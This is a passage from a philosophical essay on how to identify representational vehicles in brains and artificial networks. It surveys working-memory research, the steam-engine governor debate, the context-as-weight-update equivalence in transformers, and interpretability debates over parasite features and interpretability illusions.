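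Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed an alternative in 2008. When a neuron fires, calcium builds up at its outgoing synapses, which then release a larger share of their chemical transmitter at the next spike. In their model, this share has a resting value of 0.2, and t seconds after firing stops it is

s(t) = 0.2 + (s(0) − 0.2)e^(−t/1.5)

If a burst of firing raises the share to 0.8, the share is still about 0.51 after one second of silence and 0.28 after three. An input pulse that reaches all the neurons equally then sets off a new burst only in the group with strengthened synapses, which brings the memory back and renews it.

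During the silence, the synapses hold the remembered item, so they seem to be data. When the pulse arrives, the same synapses turn an input that carries no information about the item into an output that does, so they also seem to be the processing. Similarly, x in the XOR device seems to be processing when we describe it as determining what happens to u.

In 2017, Michael Wolff and colleagues looked for hidden traces of this kind in people. In two experiments, with 30 and 19 participants, people remembered the angles of striped patterns while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. The researchers flashed an irrelevant image during the delay, when the recordings seemed to carry little or no information about some of the remembered angles. The brain's response to the flash depended on the remembered angles. It stopped depending on the angles of patterns that participants had been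 told they could forget, but continued to depend on those they would need later.

These results fit temporary changes in synapses, but they do not show that the memory was silent. In 2021 Joao Barbosa and colleagues reanalysed the recordings with greater statistical power, and also by measuring the strength of one of the brain's rhythms instead of raw voltage. They could then decode the supposedly silent items without relying on the flash, so the earlier analysis had missed activity that was present in the recordings.

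Researchers can intervene more directly in mice. In a 2016 study, Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced the premotor cortex of mice that were planning which way to lick. The activity that distinguished left from right soon returned when they silenced one hemisphere, but not when they silenced both. Much of a synaptic trace should survive brief silencing if it fades as slowly as in Mongillo's model, so the result counts against hidden storage in that area, at least for planned movements. It also suggests that ongoing activity in the unsilenced hemisphere restored the activity in the silenced one.

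In artificial networks, experimenters can disrupt activations and synaptic changes separately. Nicolas Masse and colleagues did this in 2019 with recurrent networks of 100 units, whose connections temporarily strengthened or weakened with use. Each network had to remember a stimulus over a delay. At the end of the delay, they shuffled either the activations or the temporary synaptic changes between trials and measured how much performance suffered. If a network only had to compare a new stimulus with the remembered one, synaptic changes could carry the memory with little or no help from sustained activity. If it had to transform what it remembered, for instance by rotating a direction by 90 degrees, it relied more on activations. So the same kind of network can hold its memory in different kinds of state for different tasks, and experimenters can find out which it is using by disrupting each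 in turn.

Neurons can also keep firing while the code in their activity changes. Aishwarya Parthasarathy and colleagues trained monkeys to remember a place during two one-second delays with an irrelevant stimulus between them. In 2017, they reported that a decoder fitted to activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex during the first delay did poorly in the second, although the monkeys still remembered the place. The group later found a subspace of the activity in which one decoder worked for both delays. This shows that a later area could read a stable code, but not that any area does. The same limit applies to stable codes found when the set of responding neurons changes over days.

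Neuroscientists still disagree about how persistent the firing is. Mikael Lundqvist, Earl Miller and others argue that neurons fire in brief bursts, which look like steady firing only when researchers average many trials. Christos Constantinidis and colleagues defended persistent firing in 2018, citing evidence that differences in firing during the delay predict small errors in where a monkey later looks. Persistent firing and synaptic change are compatible, and the artificial networks used both.

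### Memory that can be written and read

Randy Gallistel thinks changes in synapses are the wrong kind of state to be a memory. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), he and Adam Philip King argued that a brain needs something like a computer's memory, where it can write a value and later read it for use in new calculations. A desert ant looking for food seems to keep a running total of the distances and directions it has walked, and uses it to go straight home. To update the total, the ant must store it in a form that the next addition can use.

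It is hard to recover past events from a synaptic weight because different histories can produce the same weight. Suppose pairing a tone with a puff of air half a second later adds 0.1 to a weight, and a gap of one second adds 0.05. A weight that starts at zero could reach 0.4 after four pairings with the short gap or eight with the long one. A process that receives only this weight cannot tell which gap occurred, although animals do learn when to expect the puff.

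Gallistel suspects that neurons store such values in molecules. Fredrik Johansson and colleagues found some support for this in 2014, when they trained single cells in the cerebellum of ferrets by stimulating the fibres that lead directly to them. The cells learned to pause their firing at the right time, after delays of up to hundreds of milliseconds. The timing of the stimulation had no pattern that could have supplied the delay, so the timing mechanism seemed to be inside the cell.

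This makes the proposal more plausible for some memories, but Gallistel's argument against weights applies only to storing a value in one synapse with a simple learning rule. A pattern of weights can still store the value. Suppose a second synapse adds 0.1 for each pairing, whatever the gap. Four pairings with a short gap then give the two synapses weights of 0.4 and 0.4, and eight pairings with a long gap give them 0.4 and 0.8, so a process that receives both weights can recover the gap.

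A memory can also be readable in several ways, so we can't call a state readable without saying what reads it. In the eight-unit network that associates the look of a rose with its smell, setting one sight unit to 1 and the others to 0 makes the smell units take the values of four of the weights. This reads the stored values, but only by running the process that uses them. Baker and colleagues point out that one could say an encrypted file represents its original contents only for those who have the key.

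The cell with the control line w meets Gallistel's demand, but the XOR device doesn't quite, because we can't put a 1 into it without knowing what it already holds. Even so, x can still control a lamp or be used to decode a message. A memory that can be written and read at will is clearly a vehicle, but a state can carry information that the system uses without being such a memory.

### Producers, messages and consumers

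If readability depends on a reader, we might find vehicles by looking for their readers. Millikan analysed representations as states that pass between a *producer* and a *consumer*. *Teleosemantics* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear these calls run into trees, look up or look down, respectively. The caller is the producer and the listener is the consumer. What a call represents depends on the listener's response, because the call is true in the circumstances where that response would help the listener survive.

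The call is easy to identify because it travels between two animals, but it is much less clear what counts as a consumer inside a brain. Rosa Cao argued in 2012 that a receiver must be able to gain rewards from its environment by acting on signals, and have some flexibility in how it responds. A single neuron hardly meets these conditions. Cao concluded that signals between single neurons have meaning only in a weak sense, and that representing the outside world requires a receiver at the level of the whole organism. But if the consumer is the whole organism, every candidate vehicle inside the brain is also part of the consumer.

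In a recurrent network, the same units seem to be the producer, the message and the consumer. Peter Godfrey-Smith's account of memory suggests how to separate these roles. He treats memory as a message from an earlier stage of an organism to a later one, though he allows unusual cases such as the genome, which he regards as a memory that cells read but that has no sender. On this account, a recurrent network's units at one moment would be the producer, their next activations the message, and the same units from then on the consumer.

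This answers the complaint that the three roles need separate parts, but it counts far too many states as representations. Each position of a swinging pendulum would be a message to its next position. *What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) gives a similar example with a row of falling dominoes. The second tile's fall indicates that the first has fallen, and it knocks over the third. But we gain nothing by saying that it represents the first tile's fall to the third, because the second tile's own fall fully explains why the third falls.

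On one account, a representation must be able to occur without the thing it represents, and the system must be able to discover its mistakes. Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake, for example, expects it to move and may later notice that it doesn't. A network that passes signals through its layers only once might classify faces as young or old by their wrinkles. If it calls a young face with painted wrinkles old, it hasn't made a mistake by its own standards, according to this account.

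The first condition does not exclude the dominoes, since a cat could knock over the second tile while the first stayed up. The second condition excludes more, but it seems too strict for simple vehicles. A frog that snaps at a pellet may make an error without ever finding out. Neither condition separates data from processing, since a system could discover its mistakes using the same units that made them.

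The idea of a consumer is more useful when a process responds to only part of a state. The cell that added up the activities of two drifting neurons responds only to their sum, so the sum is the vehicle for that cell, even if the cell sends signals back to those neurons.

### The steam engine governor

Tim van Gelder, who had defended networks against Fodor, argued in 1995 that when a system's parts continuously influence each other, there may be nothing in it to call a representation. His example was the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed constant. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms that carry metal balls. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close a valve, which lets in less steam and slows the engine. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

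If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω is the engine's speed, the arms obey the equation

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

in which n is the gearing between the engine and the spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is friction. The speed ω appears here as a given quantity, but it also changes with the valve, and so with θ. If the engine's speed stays constant, the arms come to rest where

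cos θ = g / (l(nω)²)

With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 57 degrees when the spindle turns at 6 radians per second and about 66 degrees at 7.

It is tempting to say that the angle represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder gave four reasons not to, and Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, answered each of them:

- Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replied that the word is unnecessary. The explanations still describe arms that respond to the speed and a valve that responds to the arms.
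- Correlation is not enough for representation. Bechtel agreed, but pointed out that the valve also uses the angle.
- There is not even a proper correlation, because the arms lag behind the engine. If the spindle jumps from 6 to 7 radians per second, the angle is at first still 57 degrees. Bechtel replied that a representation can be late or wrong. He cited Millikan's view that a detector built to warn of radiation leaks would represent leaks even if it only ever gave false alarms.
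- The angle and the speed determine each other at every moment, a relation that van Gelder thought too subtle for the idea of standing for something. Bechtel saw no reason why one thing could not stand for another while also influencing it.

Bechtel seems right that mutual influence doesn't rule out representation. A person steering a bicycle changes the tilt that their brain is tracking. But mutual influence brings back the symmetry of the XOR device. The engine's speed depends on the arms' angle and in turn moves the arms, so we could equally say that the speed represents the angle.

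Bechtel answers that Watt added the arms because the flywheel's speed cannot open a valve directly, and the arms turn that speed into something that can. Bechtel also divides the machine into three parts that work by different principles: steam drives the flywheel, the spinning lifts the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The vehicle can then be identified as the angle of the arms, since the linkage responds to that angle but not to how fast the arms move.

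These answers are harder to give for a recurrent network, because its units all work in much the same way and no engineer gave each of them a job. Training or evolution would have to supply the purpose. But Bechtel also distinguishes processes that *operate on* representations from representations that *figure in* processes, which does help with networks. A tax program operates on the price, which stays the same until an instruction changes it, while an activation figures in a network's processing and can change while it is in use. Van Gelder and his co-author Robert Port even allowed that a dynamical system could have representations, and their list of candidates, which included states, attractors, trajectories and parameter settings, covers both activations and weights.

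Alistair Isaac thinks that opponents of representation have relied too much on intuitions about simple devices like the governor, and recommends comparing the mind with analogue computers. One of them, the MONIAC, modelled a national economy by letting water flow between tanks. The flows affected one another continuously, but the water levels still stood for sums of money. The machine therefore shows that the parts of a system can influence one another continuously and still represent things. But people chose what the levels stood for, so it doesn't show that a brain's representations are independent of investigators.

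### Context as a change of weights

Language models show how far one can exchange activations for weights. Most are *transformers*, which process text as a series of short pieces called tokens. A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from earlier tokens, and a small feedforward network then transforms the result. The weights don't change while the model reads a prompt, but the model can still learn a new task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

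Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that one can write the effect of the earlier text, or *context*, as a change to the weights. Let a be what the attention layer passes on for the current token without the context, and c what it passes on with the context. Let W be the first table of weights in the feedforward network. The change is

ΔW = W(c − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

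where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. It follows that (W + ΔW)a = Wc. The block with altered weights and no context therefore gives exactly the same output as the original block with the context.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), let a be (1, 1) and let c be (3, 0). W turns a into (3, 1) without the context, and c into (3, 0) with it. The formula gives a ΔW with the rows (0, 0) and (−½, −½). Adding this to W gives the rows (1, 2) and (−½, ½), which turn a into (3, 0), the same output that W produces with the context.

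Real blocks also have connections that bypass the feedforward network, so they need a further adjustment. Dherin and colleagues tested the full version on a ten-layer transformer that had learned to work out simple mathematical functions from examples. The outputs of each block differed by only about a millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the text and to more realistic blocks.

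In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the equivalence between context and weight updates to the designs of widely used models, including Llama and Gemma. In one test, they asked Gemma 3 to write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and recalculated the weights before each new token. With high-precision arithmetic, the altered model always chose the same token as the original model with the prompt. With lower precision, the two agreed 87.5% of the time, and a more stable version of the method raised this to 100%.

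The weight change is different for each token. Suppose the next token in the small example gives (1, −1) without the context and (2, 0) with it. The weights should produce (2, 0), but the ΔW from the previous token has no effect on (1, −1), so the result is (−1, −1). A single fixed change can only approximate the context's effect on every token. Dherin and colleagues fitted such changes to sets of 1 to 100 tokens, and the larger sets gave better results on tokens not used in the fitting. *PatchKV* (2026) uses a similar fixed change to compensate for compressing a model's record of a long text. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes several more ways to write a context's effect into the weights.

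Even for one token, more than one change works. In the small example, the rows (0, 0) and (−1, 0) would work just as well. Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest change that gives the feedforward network's first layer the right totals. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many changes give the right output, and that in theory the whole effect of the context could go into the last layer. If these changes were vehicles, we could not tell which of them carried the information, or even which layer it was in.

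However, the equivalence does not show that a model changes its weights as it reads. Dherin and colleagues state that the hardware never performs the alternative computation. To calculate ΔW, someone must first run the attention layer with the context to find c, much as Sutter and colleagues had to work out the algorithm's answers before constructing their map. The result also holds for any prompt, even in an untrained network, so it can't be evidence that the model has learned anything.

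Dherin and colleagues also show that one can write the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, but they acknowledge that this is true of any series of additions to the weights. Their comparison with actual training is better evidence. As the number of examples grew, the calculated changes reduced errors at about the same rate as training on the same examples, and altered the weights in similar directions.

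The equivalence relates two different networks, one with the context and the original weights, the other with altered weights and no context. It therefore doesn't give two rival sets of vehicles for one network, as the two descriptions of the XOR device might. The two networks give the same output for one token, but they respond differently to interventions. Erasing part of the stored context changes what the first network does next but does not affect the second. So in this case, causal role does distinguish information in activations from information in weights.

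Conversely, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that small changes to weights have approximately the same effect as shifts in activations. Training the shifts came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of the accuracy of retraining the whole model, while adjusting only 0.04% as many numbers. But this may not hold for large changes, and training weights and shifts together did better than training either alone, which suggests that they are not fully interchangeable.

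Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, compare the two places by how much they help a model predict. For data in the context and for data that training has written into the weights, they prove the same equation:

average gain = information stored + correction of prior expectations − loss in decoding

The gain is how many fewer bits the model needs to predict something new when it has the data, and the last term is the part that the model fails to extract from what it has stored. The same measure applies to data in the context and data used for training, but the amounts can differ. In 32 comparisons with the language model GPT-2, a statistical test based on the equation correctly identified whether context or training worked better in 61,948 of 64,000 series of predictions.

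It is hard to remove one item from the context once the model has read it, because later entries in the model's record already contain information from that item. One has to delete the item from the text and recalculate everything that follows. Data in activations can therefore be as entangled as data in weights.

One kind of attention removes the distinction altogether. In *linear attention*, which Dherin and colleagues use as an illustration, each earlier token contributes two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. The layer's effect on a new token's list, q, is to multiply it by the table

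S = the sum of vkᵀ over the earlier tokens

Each entry in the table is a sum of products of two activations, so this is the same rule that stored the smell of the rose. A model can keep the table and add to it with every token it reads. S changes as quickly as an activation, but it acts on q exactly as a set of weights would. This time no one has to re-describe the network or calculate a change that never takes place. An experimenter can find out what information an entry in S carries by altering it and observing which later outputs change, without first deciding whether it is data or processing.

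## Do limits on encoding exclude the wrong vehicles?

Before altering a state to observe the effects, an experimenter has to decide which alterations change one variable and leave the others alone. If experimenters may define the variables using any reversible re-description of a network's activations, almost every algorithm for a task will fit almost every network that performs it. Many researchers therefore accept only certain simple kinds of re-description. In effect, they assume that networks carry content only in codes simple enough to find this way.

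### From separate units to linear maps

The strictest limit requires each variable to have its own unit or group of units. A looser limit also allows rotations, which turn the axes of state space together and keep them at right angles. An even looser limit allows any invertible linear map, which may also stretch the axes or tilt them towards one another.

The usual reason for these limits is that later stages can easily read the codes they allow, since a unit's weighted sum can measure how far a state lies along any direction. The network would need a lot of extra machinery to read a code that works like a look-up table. But this reason doesn't justify allowing only rotations, because weights can have any values, so units can also read directions that aren't at right angles to each other.

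Rotations and other linear maps differ more in how they let an experimenter intervene. Suppose a network is processing one input, and we want to give one of its variables the value it would have for a second input. If h is the list of activations for the first input and h′ is the list for the second, the altered activations are

h + (r·(h′ − h))w

Here r is the direction along which we read the variable, and w is the direction along which we change the network's state. We need r·w = 1 so that reading the altered state gives the second input's value. The dot means multiplying r and w item by item and adding up the results. With a single unit, r and w both pick out that unit. With a rotation, r and w must be the same direction, which can be any direction of length 1. With other linear maps, they can differ.

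### Codes that the limits leave out

Requiring separate units is clearly too strict. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. It answers "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units store the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees:

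- unit 1: 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- unit 2: 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if its two activations add up to more than 1.8. When the inputs are 0 and 1, the activations are −0.34 and 0.94. Suppose we try to change the stored value of x₁ to 1 by setting unit 1 to 0.60, its activation when both inputs are 1. The total is then 1.54, so the output is still "false", although both stored values should now be 1. If we instead rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, make the swap, and rotate them forward again, the total is 1.88 and the output is "true". The network does store x₁ and x₂, but each value is spread across both units.

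Geiger and colleagues used the standard method of training networks to search for such rotations automatically. The researcher had to choose how many dimensions each variable would occupy, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too. Researchers usually score a match by its *interchange accuracy*, the proportion of interventions after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues take a perfect score for every variable to mean that all possible interventions have matching effects, though in practice researchers usually test only a sample. The trained network that compared two pairs of items scored 100% once Geiger's group allowed rotations.

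The same group found that a perfect score can mislead. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the sentences differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". One subspace seemed to represent whether the first word entails the second, and it too scored 100%. But they could divide it into two parts that each represented one of the words, so the model had stored the words rather than the relation between them. They could not divide the variables of the same-different network this way.

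Even the loosest of the three limits may exclude genuine vehicles. Suppose a single unit stores two items, a and b, each +1 or −1, as the activation 4a + b. The four possible activations are 5, 3, −3 and −5. The sign gives a, but b is +1 at 5 and −3, and −1 at 3 and −5, so no threshold separates its two values. To read b, a process has to work out a and then subtract 4a. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) reported similar codes, based on size rather than direction, in networks that had to memorise and repeat a sequence. No separate linear subspace contained the item at a given position. This was the only solution found in networks with 48 or 64 hidden units, while networks with 128 or more learned a separate linear subspace for each position.

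These small networks are a problem for the argument from easy reading. A recurrent network runs for many steps, so it doesn't have to read in one step everything it has stored. The larger networks used linear codes, so such codes may partly reflect a network's capacity.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) also gives evidence against a narrower assumption, that each variable has a single direction. It reports that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to calculate with days. A circle needs two dimensions, but it lies in a plane, so a linear map can still isolate it.

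Later work made it less clear what the circle represents. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps, starting in an early layer. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Behaviour varied more smoothly when they made the change close to the output, which may explain why Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, who intervened there earlier in 2026, saw smooth changes. The seven-part pattern weakened but did not disappear when Gupta's group ignored the model's tendency to produce the names of days, so that tendency alone doesn't explain it.

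Gupta and colleagues also looked for contents represented by points between the days on the circle. The 2024 work had suggested that the circle represents time continuously, so that late on Monday would lie towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the state halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event, whereas moving it in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one or two hours. Expressions of uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps either, and neither did days in ordinary text.

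The vehicles for the days therefore look like seven regions of a plane, much as Shea's clusters would lead us to expect. We can find the plane with a linear map, but not how the network divides it. Models also may not calculate with the circle at all. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for problems about cyclic concepts, and that a model can arrange such concepts in a circle without using the circle to calculate.

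Researchers have described other curved codes, including a helix for numbers that Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025. Curvature alone doesn't refute the linear limit, since a curve can lie inside a flat subspace that a linear map can isolate. The small recurrent networks are a stronger counterexample because no such subspace exists for their stored items.

### A neuron that affects nothing

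Relaxing a limit that seems too strict is risky, because even linear maps can identify vehicles that don't exist. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed this.

Their first example is a thought experiment about a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". One direction in its state space controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose we add a neuron that outputs −1 when the subject is masculine and 1 when it is feminine, and give it no outgoing connections. The new model behaves exactly like the old one, and gender has no effect on whether it writes "is" or "are".

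To see what can go wrong, suppose that the state lies at −1 along the verb direction for singular subjects and at 1 for plural ones, and that the verb is plural whenever this value is above 0. Writing the gender neuron first, "the man" produces the state (−1, −1) and "the woman" produces (1, −1). We now process "the man" and try to swap in the gender of "the woman":

| What the limit allows | Reading direction r | Writing direction w | Altered state | Verb |
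|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | singular |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0) | on the boundary |
| Other linear maps | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | plural |

In the last row, we read the gender neuron and write the difference into the verb direction as well. The verb becomes plural, so the model appears to use the subject's gender to choose the verb's number. The rotation passes on half of the difference, so it would also succeed if the neuron's activations were −2 and 2.

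Sutter and colleagues call the supposed variable a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. Nobody adds inert neurons to real models, but real models often contain directions that vary with a property but play no role in the task in question.

The argument from easy reading does not help here, because the gender neuron is as easy to read as any other. No later stage reads it, so in Baker and colleagues' terms, its information is in a usable format but is not used. The intervention hides this by supplying the missing connection.

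### When two unrelated directions are enough

Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can join two such directions under fairly mild conditions. Let d be the direction that distinguishes two groups of inputs, and let s be the direction that steers the output. Both have length 1, and we measure positions from the centre of the data. There are three conditions:

- **Steering**: for some threshold S, every state further than S along s gives one output, and every state further than S in the opposite direction gives the other.
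- **Discrimination**: for some threshold D, every input in one group produces a state further than D along d, and every input in the other group produces a state further than D in the opposite direction.
- **Separation**: d and s don't lie along the same line, and gap/spread is greater than (max + S)/2D.

Here max is the largest distance along s between any input's state and the centre, gap is the smallest distance along s between any of these states and the nearer steering threshold, and spread is the largest difference along d between two inputs in the same group.

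The inequality makes sense if we let k be how far the intervention moves a state along s for each unit of difference along d. Two inputs from different groups differ by more than 2D along d, so k should be more than (max + S)/2D to push the state past the threshold wherever it started. Two inputs from the same group differ by at most spread, and swapping them shouldn't push the state across a threshold, so k must be less than gap/spread. The third condition guarantees that some value of k satisfies both bounds, and a linear map can provide any value.

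A similar theorem holds for rotations, but its conditions are stricter because a rotation can't amplify the difference between the groups. D itself must be greater than max + S, and the spread within each group must be small along both directions. Neither theorem requires a causal connection between d and s.

The proofs count a swap within a group as successful if the state crosses no threshold, so that the answer stays the same. They also assume that the network already gave the algorithm's answer, since otherwise an unchanged answer would be the wrong result. The model in the thought experiment doesn't meet this condition. It never writes "the woman are" by itself, so we can reject the supposed algorithm just by looking at the model's ordinary behaviour. The danger is greater when an algorithm describes that behaviour correctly and is wrong only about what happens inside.

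### Verbs, sums and a missing carry

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasites in real language models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate all the axes and then apply a further linear map to two of them. In Pythia 1B, they trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences and could then use the subject's gender to steer the verb's number in new pairs. In Qwen2 1.5B, swapping the gender made the intended verb form up to about 17 times more probable relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for rotations alone. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached about 12 times, so allowing only rotations may not exclude parasites either.

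Their second case is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed the supposed variable. To add 27 and 64, we carry a 1, because 7 and 4 add up to more than 9. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but in a 2025 benchmark, Aaron Mueller and colleagues found no rotation that isolated a variable for the carry. With the slightly more flexible maps, Sutter's group seemed to find one. A successful intervention replaced the variable's value for 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, and changed the model's answer from 91 to 81.

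They then removed the two dimensions that contained the supposed variable. The model's accuracy on the sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions instead left an average accuracy of 99.12% over ten trials. If the model needed the variable's dimensions to carry, removing them should have caused many more errors.

In a further, more convincing experiment, the group trained new maps to use the same difference between sums with and without a carry to change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. Each map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Carrying a 1 should change the answer by 10, and a model has no reason to have a variable that changes it by 7 whenever there is a carry. The original map's success is therefore poor evidence that the model represents the carry in those dimensions. The model may still represent the carry elsewhere, or in a non-linear code.

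Ordinary inputs also lay in different positions than they do for a genuine variable. In the two dimensions for the carry, ordinary sums lay in a central area where small changes had no effect on the answer. They formed two clusters along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. When the group repeated the analysis for the subject's grammatical number, which does control the verb, singular and plural subjects already lay in the areas that produced singular and plural verbs.

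A search limited to rotations found no vehicle for the carry, and a search with a slightly looser limit found a false one. None of these limits would have given the right answer, unless the model really has no carry variable.

It is harder to say in general when two directions are unrelated. Sutter and colleagues suggest two signs. The directions may concern unrelated features of the training data, such as gender and verb number, or moving along the first may have no effect on what the second controls. The first sign relies on what we think a competent speaker or calculator would do, so it doesn't help much with an unfamiliar algorithm. The second is more useful to a realist because it concerns the network's own causal relations. It also explains what is wrong with a parasite. The combined state has the right causes and effects, but in normal processing the part that responds to the causes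 doesn't produce the effects.

### The earlier dispute about illusions

A narrower version of this problem had already led to a dispute. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a network with one input, three hidden units and one output. Unit 1 copies the input but has no outgoing connection. Unit 2 is always at 0, though it would affect the output strongly if it were active. Unit 3 copies the input and passes it on. The output is

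2u₂ + u₃

and always equals the input. If the input is 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1). Replacing unit 3's activation with its value for an input of 5 changes the output to 5, as it should. But we get the same result by leaving unit 3 alone and making the swap along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Unit 1 supplies the information and unit 2 the effect, although in normal processing one has no influence and the other never varies.

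Makelov's group called this an *interpretability illusion* and found a likely example in GPT-2 Small. The model again had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, as with Ana, Ben and the coin. They looked for a direction that recorded which name came first, and found one in the hidden units of a feedforward network in the middle of the model. Swapping its value reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they left out the part of the direction that has no effect on the network's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Replacing all of the hidden units' activations didn't reduce the preference.

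They also found a direction that passed the same check, this one in the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its results. Swapping the value along this direction usually reversed the model's choice, even after they removed the corresponding part of the direction. Makelov and colleagues expect illusions to be common in feedforward networks. In GPT-2 Small, 3,072 hidden units feed into only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the output. Many of these might still carry information about the input.

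In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They saw the results as ordinary facts about distributed representations, since activations naturally vary in directions that later stages ignore. They also argued that the check would reject even unit 3, which everyone agrees is a good candidate. Part of the direction for unit 3 has no effect on the output, because an increase in unit 3 can cancel a decrease in unit 2. They calculated that without this part, the swap changes the output only from 1 to 1.8.

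That calculation leaves the rest of the direction shorter than before, whereas Makelov's procedure restores it to full length. Applying both versions to both directions gives these outputs:

| Direction of the swap | Whole direction | Effective part, left short | Effective part, at full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Halfway between units 1 and 2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Neither version of the check favours unit 3, so Wu's group were right that it can't identify the correct direction in this network. The check was more informative in GPT-2, where it gave very different results for the two directions. Makelov's group also conceded that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because a suitable rotation of the hidden layer gives the misleading direction the role of unit 3. But they replied that such a rotation in a real transformer would have to mix the activations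 of different components.

The two groups also disagreed about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the suspect direction changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, which they considered a failure to find anything. Makelov's group had argued that several components often contribute to one choice, so a component can matter without changing the choice by itself. This argument seems reasonable, and Wu's own results fit it. When Wu's group looked for the order of the names, no single *attention head* (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer) scored above 0%, but the combined output of the heads in one layer scored about 48%.

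The theory of parasite features supports Makelov's side on the main issue, because normal processing doesn't connect what the experimenter reads with what the experimenter changes. This reason doesn't depend on part of the direction having no effect, since a direction can belong to a parasite even if it influences other tasks.

### Interventions that create unnatural states

The state (3, 2, 1) never occurs in the three-unit network unless someone intervenes, because unit 2 is always at 0. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often create such unnatural states. Suppose the natural states for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc.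 With enough swaps, some will leave the natural range unless the natural states fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. The paper also reports unnatural states in practice with three common methods, including the one from *Interpretability at Scale*.

Some unnatural states are harmless. Replacing only unit 3's activation in the small network gives (1, 0, 5), which is also unnatural because units 1 and 3 normally agree, but the disagreement does no harm because unit 1 affects nothing. Grant and colleagues contrast such cases with interventions that activate pathways normal processing doesn't use, or that change behaviour in ways the experimenter hasn't tested for. Whether an unnatural state is harmful also depends on the claim being tested, since a change that doesn't affect the output may still matter to a claim about an intermediate layer.

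One proposal is to penalize unnatural states when training the map. In a language model with 7 billion weights, this penalty kept the altered states closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. In small artificial tasks, a version that applied only to directions with causal effects improved results on new kinds of input.

Staying within natural states would rule out the illusion in the three-unit network, since unit 2 could never become active, but it wouldn't rule out every parasite. In the thought experiment, the linear map moved "the man" to (1, 1), the natural state for "the women", but the model would never reach that state from a change in gender alone.

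### Removal, new inputs and repeated training

Other tests could narrow the list of candidates further. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that each kind of evidence leaves some hypotheses that it can't distinguish. Two candidate vehicles might pass every swap we have tried and still respond differently to another kind of intervention.

Removing a candidate tests whether the network needs it. If performance collapses, the candidate isn't an idle by-product like the gender neuron. But the collapse doesn't show which content the removed part carried, because the same dimensions may contribute to several contents, and removal can create an unnatural state that disrupts everything else. Joshi and colleagues note that such a result supports a claim about the effect of that removal on the inputs tested. It doesn't show that the mechanism is located only there.

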